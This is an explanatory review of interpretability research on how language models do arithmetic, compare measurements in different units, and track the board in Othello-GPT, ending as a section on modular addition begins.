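Researchers normally label a feature by reading the texts that activate it most, but with small sums they can test every input. Ameisen and colleagues ran Haiku on every prompt of the form "calc: a+b=" with both numbers from 0 to 99, and plotted each feature's activity at the "=" position on a 100 by 100 grid. They call this an operand plot, and it is a complete record of when the feature is active on these inputs. Nikankin and colleagues drew the same kind of plot for neurons.

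A feature that depends on only one of the two numbers appears in the plot as vertical or horizontal stripes, while a feature that depends on their sum appears as diagonal lines, because 35 + 60, 36 + 59 and 37 + 58 all lie on the same diagonal. A feature for sums ending in 5 has diagonals ten squares apart, which cover 1,000 of the 10,000 squares.

A third kind of feature is active only when each number meets its own condition, so its plot has points or patches where a vertical stripe would cross a horizontal one. Ameisen and colleagues call these lookup-table features. A feature for first numbers ending in 6 and second numbers ending in 9 would cover 100 squares, including 36 + 59 and 16 + 29.

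The operand plots also revealed mistakes in feature labels. Using ordinary texts alone, the researchers had labeled a lookup feature for 6 and 9 as a feature for any sum ending in 5. An operand plot distinguishes the two because only a feature for sums ending in 5 responds to 7 + 8. Most subjects that a language model deals with can't be plotted on such a grid, so feature labels there deserve less trust.

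### From 36 and 59 to 95

Haiku represents each number in several ways at once. For 59, it has features for exactly 59, for numbers near 59 and for numbers ending in 9. The graph then splits into two paths, one for the last digit and one for size.

| Stage | Last digit | Approximate size |
|---|---|---|
| The two numbers | Ends in 6; ends in 9 | Near 30; near 59 |
| What to add | Something ending in 9 | Something near 57 |
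| Lookup | 6 and 9 | Near 36 and near 60; near 40 and near 50 |
| The sum | Ends in 5 | Near 92 |

Ameisen and colleagues count three pathways because they separate a coarser estimate of size from a finer one. Anthropic's summary for general readers combines the two estimates into one approximate path, alongside one precise path.

Each size label gives the rough centre of a band, so "near 36" and "near 60" can lead to "near 92" even though 36 and 60 make 96. An estimate of 92 is close enough here because, among the numbers ending in 5, 95 is 3 away from it, 85 is 7 away and 105 is 13 away. Numbers with the same last digit are at least 10 apart, so picking the one closest to the estimate gives the right answer whenever the estimate is less than 5 away from the true sum.

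The size estimate thus replaces the carried 1. If the tens digits are 3 and 5 and the sum ends in 5, the answer could be 85 (as in 30 + 55) or 95 (as in 36 + 59). A schoolchild decides between them by noticing that 6 and 9 add up to more than 9. Haiku can decide because its estimate uses more than the tens digits and treats 59 as a number near 60 rather than as fifty-something. None of the labelled groups in the graph represents a carried 1.

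The two parts combine late in the network, in features for sums ending in 95 and in the logits, which are the scores of the candidate answers. Earlier features also contribute to the logits directly. For example, the lookup feature for 6 and 9 raises the logits of numbers ending in 5. Almost no feature represents the complete answer until the last few layers.

### Why the model needs a lookup step

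It might seem simpler for a feature to detect "the sum is 5" straight from the two numbers. Ameisen and colleagues show that no feature of this type can do so in one step. Its input is a sum, with one part $g(a)$ that depends on the first number and another part $h(b)$ that depends on the second. Therefore

$$[g(1)+h(4)]+[g(2)+h(3)]=[g(1)+h(3)]+[g(2)+h(4)].$$

If 1 + 4 and 2 + 3 both push the feature over its threshold, their inputs to the feature total more than twice the threshold. The inputs from 1 + 3 and 2 + 4 have the same total, so at least one of these sums must also exceed the threshold, and the feature wrongly responds to it.

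The same problem arises in the size pathway. A one-step feature for "near 92" that responded to both 36 + 56 and 56 + 36 would also have to respond to 36 + 36 or 56 + 56, whose sums are 72 and 112.

Lookup features avoid this problem because the numbers in the sums they respond to can be swapped freely. If 6 + 9 and 16 + 19 activate a lookup feature, then 6 + 19 and 16 + 9 should also activate it. A later feature for sums ending in 5 can combine the outputs of the lookup features for 6 and 9, for 7 and 8, and so on. Ten ordered pairs of last digits give a sum ending in 5, and each pair covers 100 squares, for a total of 1,000 squares in the diagonal pattern.

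This supplies much of what is missing from the account of Llama 3, but the proof covers only units that apply a threshold to a plain sum. Ameisen and colleagues describe both Haiku's neurons and the substitute's features that way. Llama 3's neurons multiply two readings of the residual stream. Such a neuron could detect a sum of 5 in one step, with one reading positive above 4.5 and the other positive below 5.5. Other models may therefore depend less on lookup features than Haiku does.

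### Suppressing one pathway at a time

To test the graph, the researchers reversed the sign of one group of features at a time in the real model and measured the effect on later features. Suppressing "ends in 6" also suppressed the lookup for 6 and 9 and the features for sums ending in 5 and in 95, but left "near 92" mostly intact. Suppressing the approximate size of either number weakened the size estimate without affecting the last-digit pathway. These results are good evidence that the two pathways are largely separate.

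With "ends in 6" suppressed, Haiku answered 98, which has the same last digit as 9 + 9. With "ends in 9" suppressed, it answered 91, although 6 + 6 would suggest 92, and Ameisen and colleagues warn against reading too much into such patterns. Both wrong answers are in the nineties, as expected if the size pathway is still working.

However, the simplest version of this explanation predicts 88 rather than 98. Both end in 8, but 88 is 4 away from 92 and 98 is 6 away. The signal about size must therefore contain more than a single estimate centred on 92. Haiku also has features that favour numbers beginning with 9, and these may have led it to 98.

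Suppressing the lookup for 6 and 9 spread the model's answer over a range of about five numbers. The model lost the last digit but kept the approximate size, as expected from the graph.

These tests are fairly easy to pass. Reversing a feature's sign is a stronger intervention than removing it, and the researchers typically applied the change at whichever layer gave the largest effect. They also note that the way the intervention works almost guarantees the effect of one feature on the next. Most of the evidence therefore comes from the changes several steps later, especially those in the final answer.

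Because one sum could be a special case, Ameisen and colleagues also examined the fixed weights between all features active on at least 10 of the 10,000 sums. Most of the connections made sense, and they had the same general arrangement, in which features for the numbers feed lookup features, which feed features for the sum. That result concerns the substitute network, though, and the suppression experiments tested only a small part of it in Haiku itself. Outside researchers can't repeat those experiments on Haiku because its weights are not public, but Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced software for drawing such graphs with open models.

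### The same features in tables and citations

Lindsey and colleagues found the lookup feature for 6 and 9 active in passages of ordinary text that had no plus sign. One was a table of astronomical measurements. Each observation had lasted 38 or 39 minutes, the latest had begun at minute 6, and the model had to predict that it ended at minute 45. Another was a table of business costs in which a figure rose by about $9,000, from $26,880 to $35,820, so the thousands went from 26 to 35.

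The oddest cases were academic citations. The journal *Polymer* published its first volume in 1960, so adding the volume number to 1959 gives the year of publication, which is 1995 for volume 36. The attribution graph for the prediction of 1995 contains five features also seen in the plain sums, along with features for journals founded around 1960 and for journals founded in years ending in 0.

The researchers then replaced the lookup feature for 6 and 9 with the one for 9 and 9, and the prediction changed from 1995 to 1998. This is stronger evidence than the feature's activity in the tables because it shows that the model uses the feature to get the date. The result is also hard to explain with a memorised list of sums, unless the model stores citations and calculator prompts together. Naganna and colleagues found similar reuse across symbols, word problems and code in Llama 3, but their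 prompts all stated the arithmetic problem explicitly. With *Polymer*, the model has to determine that it needs to add and which two numbers to use, and Lindsey and colleagues don't know how it does that.

Haiku also uses lookup features when a sum is only a step towards the answer. Given the line of code "assert (4 + 5) * 3 ==", it correctly continues with 27. On their own, the lookup features for 4 and 5 promote the wrong answer, 9. The graph suggests that other features, which respond to the type of expression, counteract this and let later parts of the network use the 9 in the multiplication. So a lookup feature can supply an intermediate result as well as promote a final answer.

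### The model's own explanation

Lindsey and colleagues asked Haiku to answer 36 + 59 in one word, then asked how it had got 95. Its reply described adding 6 and 9 to make 15, carrying the 1, and adding 3, 5 and 1 to make 9. The researchers drew an attribution graph for the 95 in this conversation and found the same features as in the plain sum.

The model's explanation is partly right, since it does combine 6 and 9 to get the last digit. But the graph contains no sign of the carried 1, and the explanation omits the size estimate. Anthropic suggests that the model learned to explain sums by imitating explanations people had written, but learned to calculate them during training without such explanations to guide it. If so, a model's fluent explanation of how it reached an answer is poor evidence that it used that method.

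The model may still compute a carry, because the graph captures only part of what happens and the error nodes could hide one. Models can also sometimes report their internal states correctly. The experiments in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* planted the representation of a known concept in a model's activations, and in some scenarios the model detected the concept and named it correctly.

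Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) describes a small set of internal patterns, each tied to a word, that newer Claude models can report. When the researchers asked a model to work out 3² − 2 silently while copying an unrelated sentence, the patterns for "nine" and then "seven" appeared. When they swapped the soccer pattern for the rugby one, the model reported thinking of rugby. These patterns make up less than a tenth of the model's internal activity. The full paper, *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, contrasts them with a much larger amount of automatic processing.

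A model may be able to report the result of one step in a longer calculation, such as the 9 in 3² − 2, but not an estimate it forms within a single addition, such as "near 92". This would reconcile the findings, but it is a conjecture, because the later experiments used newer models and different tasks.

### Heuristics or steps of a procedure?

Both pathways count as heuristics, since neither "ends in 5" nor "near 92" determines the answer alone. Ameisen and colleagues take this view and contrast their findings with "a coherent procedural program with a single confident output".

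However, the lookups have to come before the sums, and each sum feature draws on particular lookups, so Ameisen and colleagues prefer the term "Graph of Heuristics" to "bag of heuristics." One can also describe the computation as a procedure: look up the last digit, estimate the sum to within 5, and take the nearest number with that last digit. The two constraints are steps in this procedure, but they are still heuristics.

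Whether the procedure is compact depends on how Haiku estimates the sum. Finding the last digit takes only the hundred single-digit sums, however long the numbers are. The estimate has to be within 5 of the correct sum, or about 5% for a sum of 95 and 0.05% for a sum of 9,500. Haiku appears to build its estimate from overlapping patches such as "near 36 and near 60" and "near 40 and near 50". The three-step description is short partly because it omits these patches, and a larger range of numbers would require more of them.

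## Comparing quantities with different units

Llama 3 and Claude 3.5 Haiku get nearly all small additions right, so researchers can learn little about their methods from the answers alone. They can learn more from comparisons of measurements, because small models often make mistakes when the two quantities are close, and a model using an exact rule would make different mistakes from one using a few rough clues.

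In a study released in June 2026, researchers asked language models questions such as "Which is larger, 110 cm or 1.2 m?" They concluded that language models weigh clues about the numerals and the units rather than first converting both lengths exactly to one unit. They tested seven models with 4 to 32 billion parameters from two open families, Alibaba's Qwen3 and the Allen Institute for AI's Olmo 3. The prompt ended with "The answer is", and the models completed it with one of the two quantities, without written working.

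### An exact rule and two clues

Write $r$ for a numeral and $s$ for the size of its unit in metres. The first length is larger if $r_1s_1$ is greater than $r_2s_2$. In logarithms to base 10, that means the following margin is positive:

$$M=(\log r_1-\log r_2)+(\log s_1-\log s_2).$$

For 110 cm and 1.2 m, the numerals contribute log(110/1.2), or about 1.96. A centimetre is a hundredth of a metre, so the units contribute −2. The margin is about −0.04, so 1.2 m is larger.

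A model could also use two coarse clues, which side has the larger numeral and which side has the larger unit.

| Question | Larger numeral | Larger unit | Margin | Right answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 m or 3 cm | 5 m | 5 m | 2.22 | 5 m |
| 110 cm or 1.2 m | 110 cm | 1.2 m | −0.04 | 1.2 m |
| 130 cm or 1.2 m | 130 cm | 1.2 m | 0.03 | 130 cm |

When the clues agree, as they do for many pairs of very different lengths, they are always right. They fail on close pairs. Different metric units differ by a factor of at least 10, so two lengths in different units can be nearly equal only if the smaller unit has the larger numeral, which makes the clues conflict. In the last two rows, the clues are identical but the right answer changes, so no way of weighing them gets both questions right, while the exact rule does.

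The models' accuracy fell as the margin approached zero, and their errors were concentrated where the two clues cancel out. This happened with lengths and masses, and with several wordings of the question. The models tended to do better with "centimeter" than with "cm", and tended to find comparisons between metric and imperial units harder than comparisons within one system.

### Predicting the model's preferences

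To find out which account fits better, the researchers measured how strongly a model preferred one answer over the other by taking the difference between the two answers' average log-probabilities. They then fitted linear regressions, which they call surrogate models, to predict this preference from different sets of features. A successful surrogate has to predict the model's mistakes as well as its correct answers.

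The researchers class a feature as heuristic if it keeps only coarse information: which side is larger, whether a value exceeds a certain power of ten, or which units appear. They treat the exact margin between the two sides as a control.

For Qwen3-4B-Base on metric lengths, the exact margin explains 0.690 of the variance in the model's preferences over all test questions, where 1 would be perfect prediction and 0 would be no better than always guessing the average preference. It explains only 0.022 among close pairs, those with a margin between −0.2 and 0.2, where neither length is more than about 1.6 times the other. The two clues, entered only as signs (+1 if the first side is larger, −1 if the second is), explain 0.817 over all questions and 0.763 among close pairs. These figures measure how well the model's preferences can be predicted, not how often it answers correctly.

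The very low figure for the exact margin counts less against it than it seems to, because the margin hardly varies among close pairs and so can't explain much variation in anything that changes smoothly with it. We still need to explain why the model's preferences vary a good deal on these pairs and why the two signs predict most of that variation.

The advantage comes from how coarse the clues are. When given the same two differences as exact logarithms, the regression explained 0.712 overall and 0.063 among close pairs, barely more than the margin did.

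The results for the same model were similar in most of the other settings:

| Setting | Exact margin, all pairs | Exact margin, close pairs | Two signs, all pairs | Two signs, close pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Metric length | 0.690 | 0.022 | 0.817 | 0.763 |
| Imperial length | 0.647 | 0.021 | 0.810 | 0.710 |
| Metric against imperial length | 0.777 | −0.057 | 0.703 | −0.060 |
| Metric mass | 0.512 | 0.016 | 0.724 | 0.723 |
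| Metric against imperial mass | 0.675 | 0.010 | 0.785 | 0.635 |

The exception is comparing metric with imperial lengths, where the signs do worse than the exact margin overall and are useless among close pairs. One likely reason is that a metre and a yard are almost the same size. The difference between them has the same sign as the difference between a kilometre and an inch, but the model apparently doesn't respond to the two in the same way.

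Clues that record whether each difference passes a power of ten do better there, at 0.851 and 0.303. But with metric units, such clues are hard to tell apart from the exact rule. A metre is exactly 100 centimetres, so the clue "the numeral is more than 100 times larger" correctly identifies 130 cm as longer than 1.2 m and 110 cm as shorter. The signs can't make this distinction, so they are a cleaner test.

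### Could noisy conversion explain the errors?

Lower accuracy on close pairs is not, on its own, evidence for heuristics. A model that converted both lengths to a common scale, but imprecisely, would also fail mainly on those pairs.

Language models do seem to hold imprecise sizes of this kind. *Weber's Law in Transformer Magnitude Representations* (2026) reports that they represent numbers on a roughly logarithmic scale, so a given amount of noise would blur together numbers within a certain ratio of each other, whatever their size. In *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say*, Yuchi, Du and Eisner (2026) trained linear probes on seven models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, using pairs of numbers in different notations, such as 5.7 × 10² and 580. The probes could read the logarithm of each number, but comparisons based on these readings were no better than chance when the numbers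 were within about 15% of each other.

Knowing which side has the larger numeral and which has the larger unit helps predict a model's preference even when the exact margin is known. It shouldn't help if the model computes the margin and adds random noise. For Qwen3-4B-Base on metric lengths, these two clues explain 44% of the variance that the margin leaves unexplained, and 70% among close pairs. Over all pairs, the figure ranges from 35% to 54% in the six models for which the researchers report it.

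Part of the overall gain could appear even if the model converted units correctly. A linear regression on the margin assumes that the preference grows in proportion to the margin, so that a margin of 6 produces twice the preference of a margin of 3. If the model's preference had already reached its maximum at a margin of 3, that assumption would fail and signs would fit better.

A more serious version of the objection is that the noise might arise only when the model has to convert units. A model could be exact and confident when comparing 110 cm with 120 cm, which requires no conversion, but hesitant when comparing 110 cm with 1.2 m. The two signs would pick up this difference, because the unit sign is zero when the units match. The scores for close metric lengths are what we would expect if many of the pairs share a unit. The numeral sign alone scores −0.195 and the unit sign alone −0.503,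 but together they reach 0.763. Yuchi and colleagues found a similar contrast in notation. Their models compared numbers in the same notation with 100% accuracy, but got only 50% to 70% right when the notations differed.

Comparisons between metric and imperial units are a better test of this version because the two units never match, but the results are mixed. The signs still explain 0.635 of the variance among close masses, which suggests that the model consistently favors one clue when the two conflict, but they explain none of it among close lengths. The data therefore count against a model that converts everything with random noise, but are compatible with one that compares exactly within a unit and uses a rougher method between units.

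Noise doesn't fully explain the errors in the notation experiments either. A separate probe, trained to read which number was larger, was more than 90% accurate on the same pairs that the models answered badly. Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B almost always chose the second number, whatever the values. Those models contained the information needed for a better answer, but their output didn't reflect it.

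Psychologists face a similar ambiguity with people, who compare numbers more slowly and less accurately when the parts conflict with the whole. With 83 and 29, for instance, the 9 is larger than the 3 but belongs to the smaller number. *Congruency and distance effects vary across simultaneous and sequential two-digit integer, fraction* notes that this effect may mean people process the digits separately, but they may also take in the size of the whole number directly. Interference from the parts doesn't prove that there is no representation of the whole.

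### Swapping the clues inside the model

Regressions on a model's output can't show what it represents internally, so the researchers also intervened on Qwen3-4B-Base. They used distributed alignment search to find two subspaces of the residual stream at the last token of the second unit, one for the difference between the numerals and one for the difference between the units. Each subspace had 512 dimensions, and together they made up 40% of the model's 2,560-dimensional vector, so these were large interventions.

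Suppose the model is comparing 3 cm with 2 m and would answer "2 m". The researchers replace the numeral subspace with its value from "110 cm or 1.2 m", where the numeral difference is 1.96, and the unit subspace with its value from "4 cm or 7 mm", where the unit difference is 1. The sum, 2.96, is positive, so the model should now choose the first quantity, "3 cm".

After training on 20,000 such examples, the researchers tested the swaps on 1,000 new ones. The swap should change the answer in half of these, so chance was 50%. The model gave the predicted answer about 88% of the time when they intervened at layer 8, and 92% to 96% of the time at layer 20, depending on the random seed. Results were qualitatively similar with subspaces totalling from 256 to 2,048 dimensions.

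The researchers ran the same test with two other descriptions. One had a variable for each length after conversion to a common scale, and the other had four variables, one for each numeral and each unit. Both did better than chance but worse than the description using the two differences, in every setting and in the other models they tried. This is the study's best evidence that the models don't mainly answer by converting the lengths to a common scale.

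It isn't evidence that the model combines the differences coarsely. The predicted answer in each test comes from adding the two exact differences, and that sum is the margin itself:

$$(\log r_1-\log r_2)+(\log s_1-\log s_2)=(\log r_1+\log s_1)-(\log r_2+\log s_2).$$

The right-hand side converts each length and then compares them. The left-hand side compares the numerals and the units separately and then adds the results. Both are exact, so a model could compare lengths accurately without converting them. The interventions support the left-hand order of steps, while the evidence that the comparison is coarse comes from the regressions and the errors.

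The researchers don't claim that their method uniquely identifies the mechanism. They point out that linear surrogates can miss interactions between clues. They also note that the interventions test whether the model represents chosen variables, but don't identify all the components that do the computing.

If their account is right, the mechanism is much simpler than the collection of heuristics that Nikankin and colleagues found for arithmetic. Two clues account for most of the explained variance, which rises only from 0.817 to 0.886 on metric lengths when all the heuristic features are included. Such a method is easy to describe, but it fails on many close pairs, so it isn't a compact algorithm.

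### Other uses of error patterns

The same strategy works for questions about facts, where a model can know the relevant numbers and still not use them. In *Knowing the Facts but Choosing the Shortcut*, Lehmann, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested ten models with 1 to 32 billion parameters on questions such as which of two rivers is longer. They also asked each model for the two lengths separately. If a model chose by comparing those lengths, it should pick the river it gave the greater length, even when the lengths were wrong.

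The models' choices often didn't match their own numbers. A regression that used only the order of the two names, their popularity and their association with words like "longest" predicted the smallest models' choices better than those numbers did. Popular things are often bigger, so a model can choose correctly from popularity alone. Lehmann and colleagues therefore also built a balanced set of questions in which each clue was right half the time, independently of the others. On this set, Qwen3-1.7B was about twice as likely to be right when the larger item was in the position it favoured.

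Models with 32 billion parameters relied more on their numerical estimates, especially when the two estimates were far apart. This is sensible, since even a poor estimate is enough to rank the Nile above a short river. One model can therefore use a rule on some questions and clues on others, so a single label for its method may be wrong.

*Same Quantity, Different Answer* (Atta-Duncan, 2026) tested five systems on word problems in which the quantities were restated in smaller units, such as 200 cm for 2 m. The three Qwen3.5 systems did about as well as on the original problems, but Mistral Small 4 fell from 98.0% to 69.9% correct. It gave 265 answers that were wrong by an exact power of ten. An imprecise sense of size would produce errors of 7% or 30%, and hardly ever a factor of exactly 100. This suggests that the model did the arithmetic correctly but skipped or misapplied the unit conversion.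 However, these systems could write text before their final answer, so their mistakes are not direct evidence of what a model does in a single forward pass.

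## Local rules for the board in Othello-GPT

The models in the comparison experiments combined clues to choose an answer. Othello-GPT, a small transformer that predicts legal moves in the board game Othello, seems to combine clues earlier, to work out which discs are where. It has 25 million parameters and 8 layers. It was not trained on ordinary text, so it is a language model only in the sense that it predicts the next token. It is useful for research because anyone can compute the correct board after a list of moves and compare it with what the network represents.

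In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8 by 8 board that starts with four discs in the centre. A move is legal if it traps at least one of the opponent's discs in a straight or diagonal line between the new disc and another of the player's discs. The trapped discs then change colour. A disc can change colour many times in a game, so a list of who played where does not directly show each disc's current colour.

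### The board inside the network

Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained the model on 20 million games of random legal moves. Each move is one token, such as A4, and the input contains no board, colours or rules. On new games, the model's top prediction was illegal 0.01% of the time. Memorised games can't explain this, because a version trained without any game that opened with C5, one of the four possible first moves, still had an error rate of only 0.02%.

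They then trained probes to read the state of every square from the residual stream. Linear probes for "black", "white" and "empty" were wrong more than 20% of the time, while small neural networks used as probes got the error down to 1.7%. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, showed that the linear probes had done badly because of their labels. The model represents a disc as belonging to the player about to move ("mine") or to the opponent ("theirs"), so the labels swap after each move. With these labels, linear probes were at least 99% accurate from the middle layers onwards.

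A score like that needs a baseline, because much of the board is easy to guess. *How High Is 0.6?* (Garg, 2026) found that a classifier given the player who placed each disc, but ignoring all flips, gets 81% of squares right. The old linear probe for black and white does worse than the equivalent baseline for those labels. The probe for "mine" and "theirs" closes 92% of the gap between its baseline and a perfect score, so the network does represent the effects of flips.

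Othello-GPT uses its internal representation of the board to predict moves. Li and colleagues edited the residual stream until their probe decoded a different owner for one disc, and the predicted moves changed to fit the edited board. Nanda and colleagues did the same by adding a single vector at each layer. Across 1,000 test positions, the model's predictions differed from the legal moves on the edited board by an average of 0.10 moves, compared with 2.72 without the edit.

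These experiments mattered because researchers disagreed about whether a network trained only to predict sequences could learn more than surface statistics. The experiments did not show how the network computes the board from the moves, or the legal moves from the board.

### A rule about A4, B4 and C4

In July 2024, four researchers published an interim study of both steps. Their best guess was that the network computes the board with many independent rules, each covering a small part of it, but they could not rule out that the network also uses a single compact algorithm.

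Identifying blank squares has a simple, exact solution, because a square outside the centre is blank until someone plays there. According to a companion note, *How OthelloGPT computes that cells are blank*, attention heads in the first layer pass information about which squares have been played from earlier moves to the current one. Nanda and colleagues had found much the same mechanism, and after that first attention step their probe could tell blank squares from occupied ones with 98.9% accuracy.

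Ownership is harder. A second note, *How OthelloGPT computes if a cell is mine or yours*, traces one rule in detail. If a player has just played A4, and B4 and C4 are not blank, the rule shifts B4, C4 and D4 towards "theirs". The four squares lie in a line from the edge of the board. If the move captured discs along that line, B4 and C4 must now both belong to the player who made it, the opponent of whoever moves next. But the move might have captured discs in another direction instead, and then B4 or C4 could still be "mine".

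Neuron 421 in layer 1 carries out the rule (the layers run from 0 to 7). A neuron in layer 0 responds to A4 and activates it. Another layer-0 neuron suppresses it if B4 is missing from the earlier moves, using information from three attention heads. The note compares the rule with what happened in 50 games:

| After A4 | Games | Neuron 421 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| B4 and C4 are both "theirs" | 37 | Active | Correct shift |
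| B4 or C4 is blank | 6 | Inactive | No shift |
| B4 or C4 is "mine" | 7 | Active | Wrong shift, corrected later |

In six of the seven misfires, the probes showed the correct owner only at layer 3 or 4, after other parts of the network had overridden the neuron's output.

The note also measures the rule's contribution in one position, where C4 went from undecided to "theirs" between layers 0 and 1. The neuron supplied about 37% of that shift, and about 60% of its activation came from A4, so the rule explains between 20% and 25% of the change. Two similar neurons supplied much of the rest. This is good evidence for one rule, but the claim that the whole board comes from such rules was a conjecture, supported mainly by the fact that the probed owners of many squares change back and forth from layer to layer.

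### Neurons for legal moves

The evidence for the second step is broader. Each of the 1,036 board patterns is one way for a move to be legal, by trapping a particular line of discs. The researchers looked for neurons that are active exactly when the board contains at least one of a small group of patterns that all make the same move legal.

Each neuron received an F1 score, which reaches 1 only if the neuron responds to every position with one of its patterns and to no others. Over 60,000 positions, 610 neurons scored above 0.99. Those in layers 4 to 6 covered 75.2% of the patterns. Lowering the threshold to 0.9 and including neurons that serve more than one move raised coverage to 90.6%. The true coverage may be higher, because only 960 of the 1,036 patterns are for the 60 playable squares. The rest are for the four centre squares, where nobody can ever play.

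These matches are much closer than those in the arithmetic experiments, where a neuron needed only a 60% overlap with its label. The researchers also removed pattern neurons and measured how the model's predictions changed.

In layers 3 to 6, removing a neuron lowered the probability of its move by an average of 1.5 percentage points and changed the probabilities of other squares by 0.03 points. The effect is specific but small, since each move should have a probability of about 10% when ten are legal. Several neurons may support the same move, or these neurons may not matter much, so this test alone is weak evidence.

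Removing pattern neurons in the last layer raised the probability of the move by an average of 15 percentage points. These neurons recognise the same kinds of pattern as those in earlier layers, but their value vectors lower the move's logit. The researchers suggest that this comes from training on random games, where every legal move is equally likely, so the best prediction gives them all the same probability. If a move is legal along three lines, the earlier layers might raise its logit three times, and the last layer could then lower it to the level of the others. They did not test this explanation.

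The researchers also found what they call clock neurons, which respond mainly to how many moves the players have made. Corners and edges are rarely playable early in a game, so the move number helps predict which squares are playable. How the network uses these neurons is unknown.

Clock neurons and the A4 rule are heuristics in the full sense because neither is enough to determine the answer. A complete board pattern, however, guarantees that the move is legal, so a network that checked all the patterns correctly would be applying the exact rule of the game, written out once for each place on the board. "Bag of heuristics" therefore describes the first step, working out the board, better than the second, finding the legal moves.

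### Why eight layers favour local rules

A person following a game keeps one board and updates it after each move. Each update depends on the one before, because earlier flips determine who owns each disc and therefore which discs the next move flips. A game can last 60 moves, so this method can take 60 sequential steps. Nanda and colleagues point out that a transformer using this method would need as many layers as the longest game has moves. Othello-GPT has eight layers, and it must also find the legal moves within them.

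It might seem that the network could reuse the board it computed one move earlier. However, attention in any layer can read only what previous layers have written at other positions. Suppose the board is complete after layer 5. At the next move, only layers 6 and 7 can read the finished board, and by then the new board should be complete too. Layers 0 to 5 have access only to unfinished versions of earlier boards. A rule that is usually right given partial information, with later layers to correct it, may be close to the best available method. (A model that wrote out the board after every move would not have this problem, because its first layer could read the written board.)

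The same limit helps explain why the network has so many separate neurons. A program could loop over the squares and apply one general check to each. A forward pass has no loop, so even a network designed by hand would need a copy of the check for every square, all running at once, as a parallel adder circuit does for digits. Finding hundreds of local neurons is therefore weaker evidence against an orderly method than it first appears.

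Nobody has proved that local rules are the best an eight-layer network can do, and another parallel method may exist. The network is also large for such a simple game, and the 2024 researchers worried that it has room for a great many rules and that a smaller network might have to learn something more compact.

### What later experiments found

In *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*, Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025) followed up the 2024 study with a more systematic search. Two of them had worked on the earlier study, so this is not an independent check. For every neuron, they fitted a decision tree that predicts its activation from at most four yes-or-no questions about the board and the latest move. In layer 5, the trees explained more than 70% of the variance for 913 of the 2,048 neurons. When the researchers replaced the activations of these well-explained neurons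 with the trees' predictions, in several layers at once, the model still predicted legal moves accurately. Accuracy dropped sharply when they used the neurons' average activations instead.

Singh and colleagues also ran a more careful ablation. For each square, they chose two patterns that make it legal and removed the neurons for one of them. If the trees are right, this should lower the move's probability when that pattern makes it legal and have little effect when the other pattern does. For the 48 squares outside the middle of the board, the move lost at least nine tenths of its probability in 34% of the first kind of position and 8% of the second. This is much stronger evidence than the 2024 study's average drop of 1.5 points. Still, the move kept more than a tenth of its probability in about two thirds of the first kind of position, and they conclude that they are missing other mechanisms.

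Some of what the local rules don't explain may not be local. Jim Maar's post *Exploring how OthelloGPT computes its world model* (2025), as Singh and colleagues describe it, identifies global "flip" circuits that carry changes of ownership from one move to later ones. Singh and colleagues don't count these circuits as rule-based. If they are right, the first step combines local rules with a more general mechanism, a possibility the 2024 researchers had left open. The board representation is also more orderly than a separate set of directions for each square. *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions* (2026) reports a structure that represents squares and colours as distinct concepts.

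Nanda and colleagues found that from about the middle of a game, the correct legal moves sometimes appear in an earlier layer of the network than the complete board, and that this becomes more common towards the end. Simpler clues may be enough to predict legal moves when few squares are empty and most of them are playable. Editing the network's internal representation of the board still changes its predictions late in the game, so it seems to use both the board and these simpler clues.

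More basically, researchers disagree about whether such networks have a proper model of the board at all. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven language models on Othello and concluded that all of them learn the board layout. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, were more sceptical. They gave Othello models small new tasks whose answers depended only on the board, and checked whether the models treated identical boards alike and different boards differently. A transformer already trained on Othello scored 0.70 and 0.62 on these two measures, where 1 is perfect, while one that started from random weights scored 0.71 and 0.84. When they trained models to output the board, the boards often contained mistakes but still had the correct set of legal moves.

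Vafa and colleagues cite the 2024 study in support, describing its finding as heuristics "rather than a coherent world model". That contrast is too sharp, because a world model is something a network represents, and the network can use a bag of heuristics to compute it. In Othello-GPT, many local rules appear to produce an internal board that is more than 99% accurate and that controls the predicted moves. The new tasks instead test whether a network relies on the board when it learns to do something different.

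Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026), in *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*, trained their own Othello model and found that it represents squares less accurately when they don't affect the next legal moves, though still better than chance. Their analysis of training suggests that representing these squares doesn't directly help the model predict the next move, but that it learns them anyway because they matter for later moves and it uses the same parameters at every position.

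Othello-GPT's errors also depend on its training data. *From States to Dynamics* (Cao, Hindupur and Ba, 2026) describes earlier work on a version trained on championship games, a far smaller set than the random ones. That version sometimes predicts a move after one sequence but not after another that leads to the same board. The version trained on random games does not have this fault, but Cao and colleagues found that the total probability it gives to illegal moves rises during the game, reaching 7.1% by move 58.

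In Garg's tests, errors were concentrated in positions that followed a pass, when a player with no legal move misses a turn. The model's top prediction was legal in 98.67% of these positions, compared with 99.94% of all positions. The list of moves doesn't mark passes. Some attention heads read only every second move, which normally separates one player's moves from the other's, and a pass breaks that pattern. A shortcut based on alternating turns would fail in exactly these positions, although no one has yet traced the errors to it.

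## A compact algorithm in small networks trained on modular addition

Othello-GPT seems to work out the board mainly with local rules. The clearest case of a network learning a compact algorithm instead comes from modular addition, in which numbers wrap around like the hours on a clock. Eight hours after six o'clock, it is two o'clock, because 8 + 6 is 14 and dividing 14 by 12 leaves a remainder of 2. Mathematicians write this as 8 + 6 = 2 (mod 12) and call 12 the modulus. The possible answers run from 0 to 11.

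In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer only on addition modulo 113. The network had four attention heads and 512 neurons. Each number was a separate token, so the network started with no information that 57 is closer to 58 than to 3. It trained on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers.

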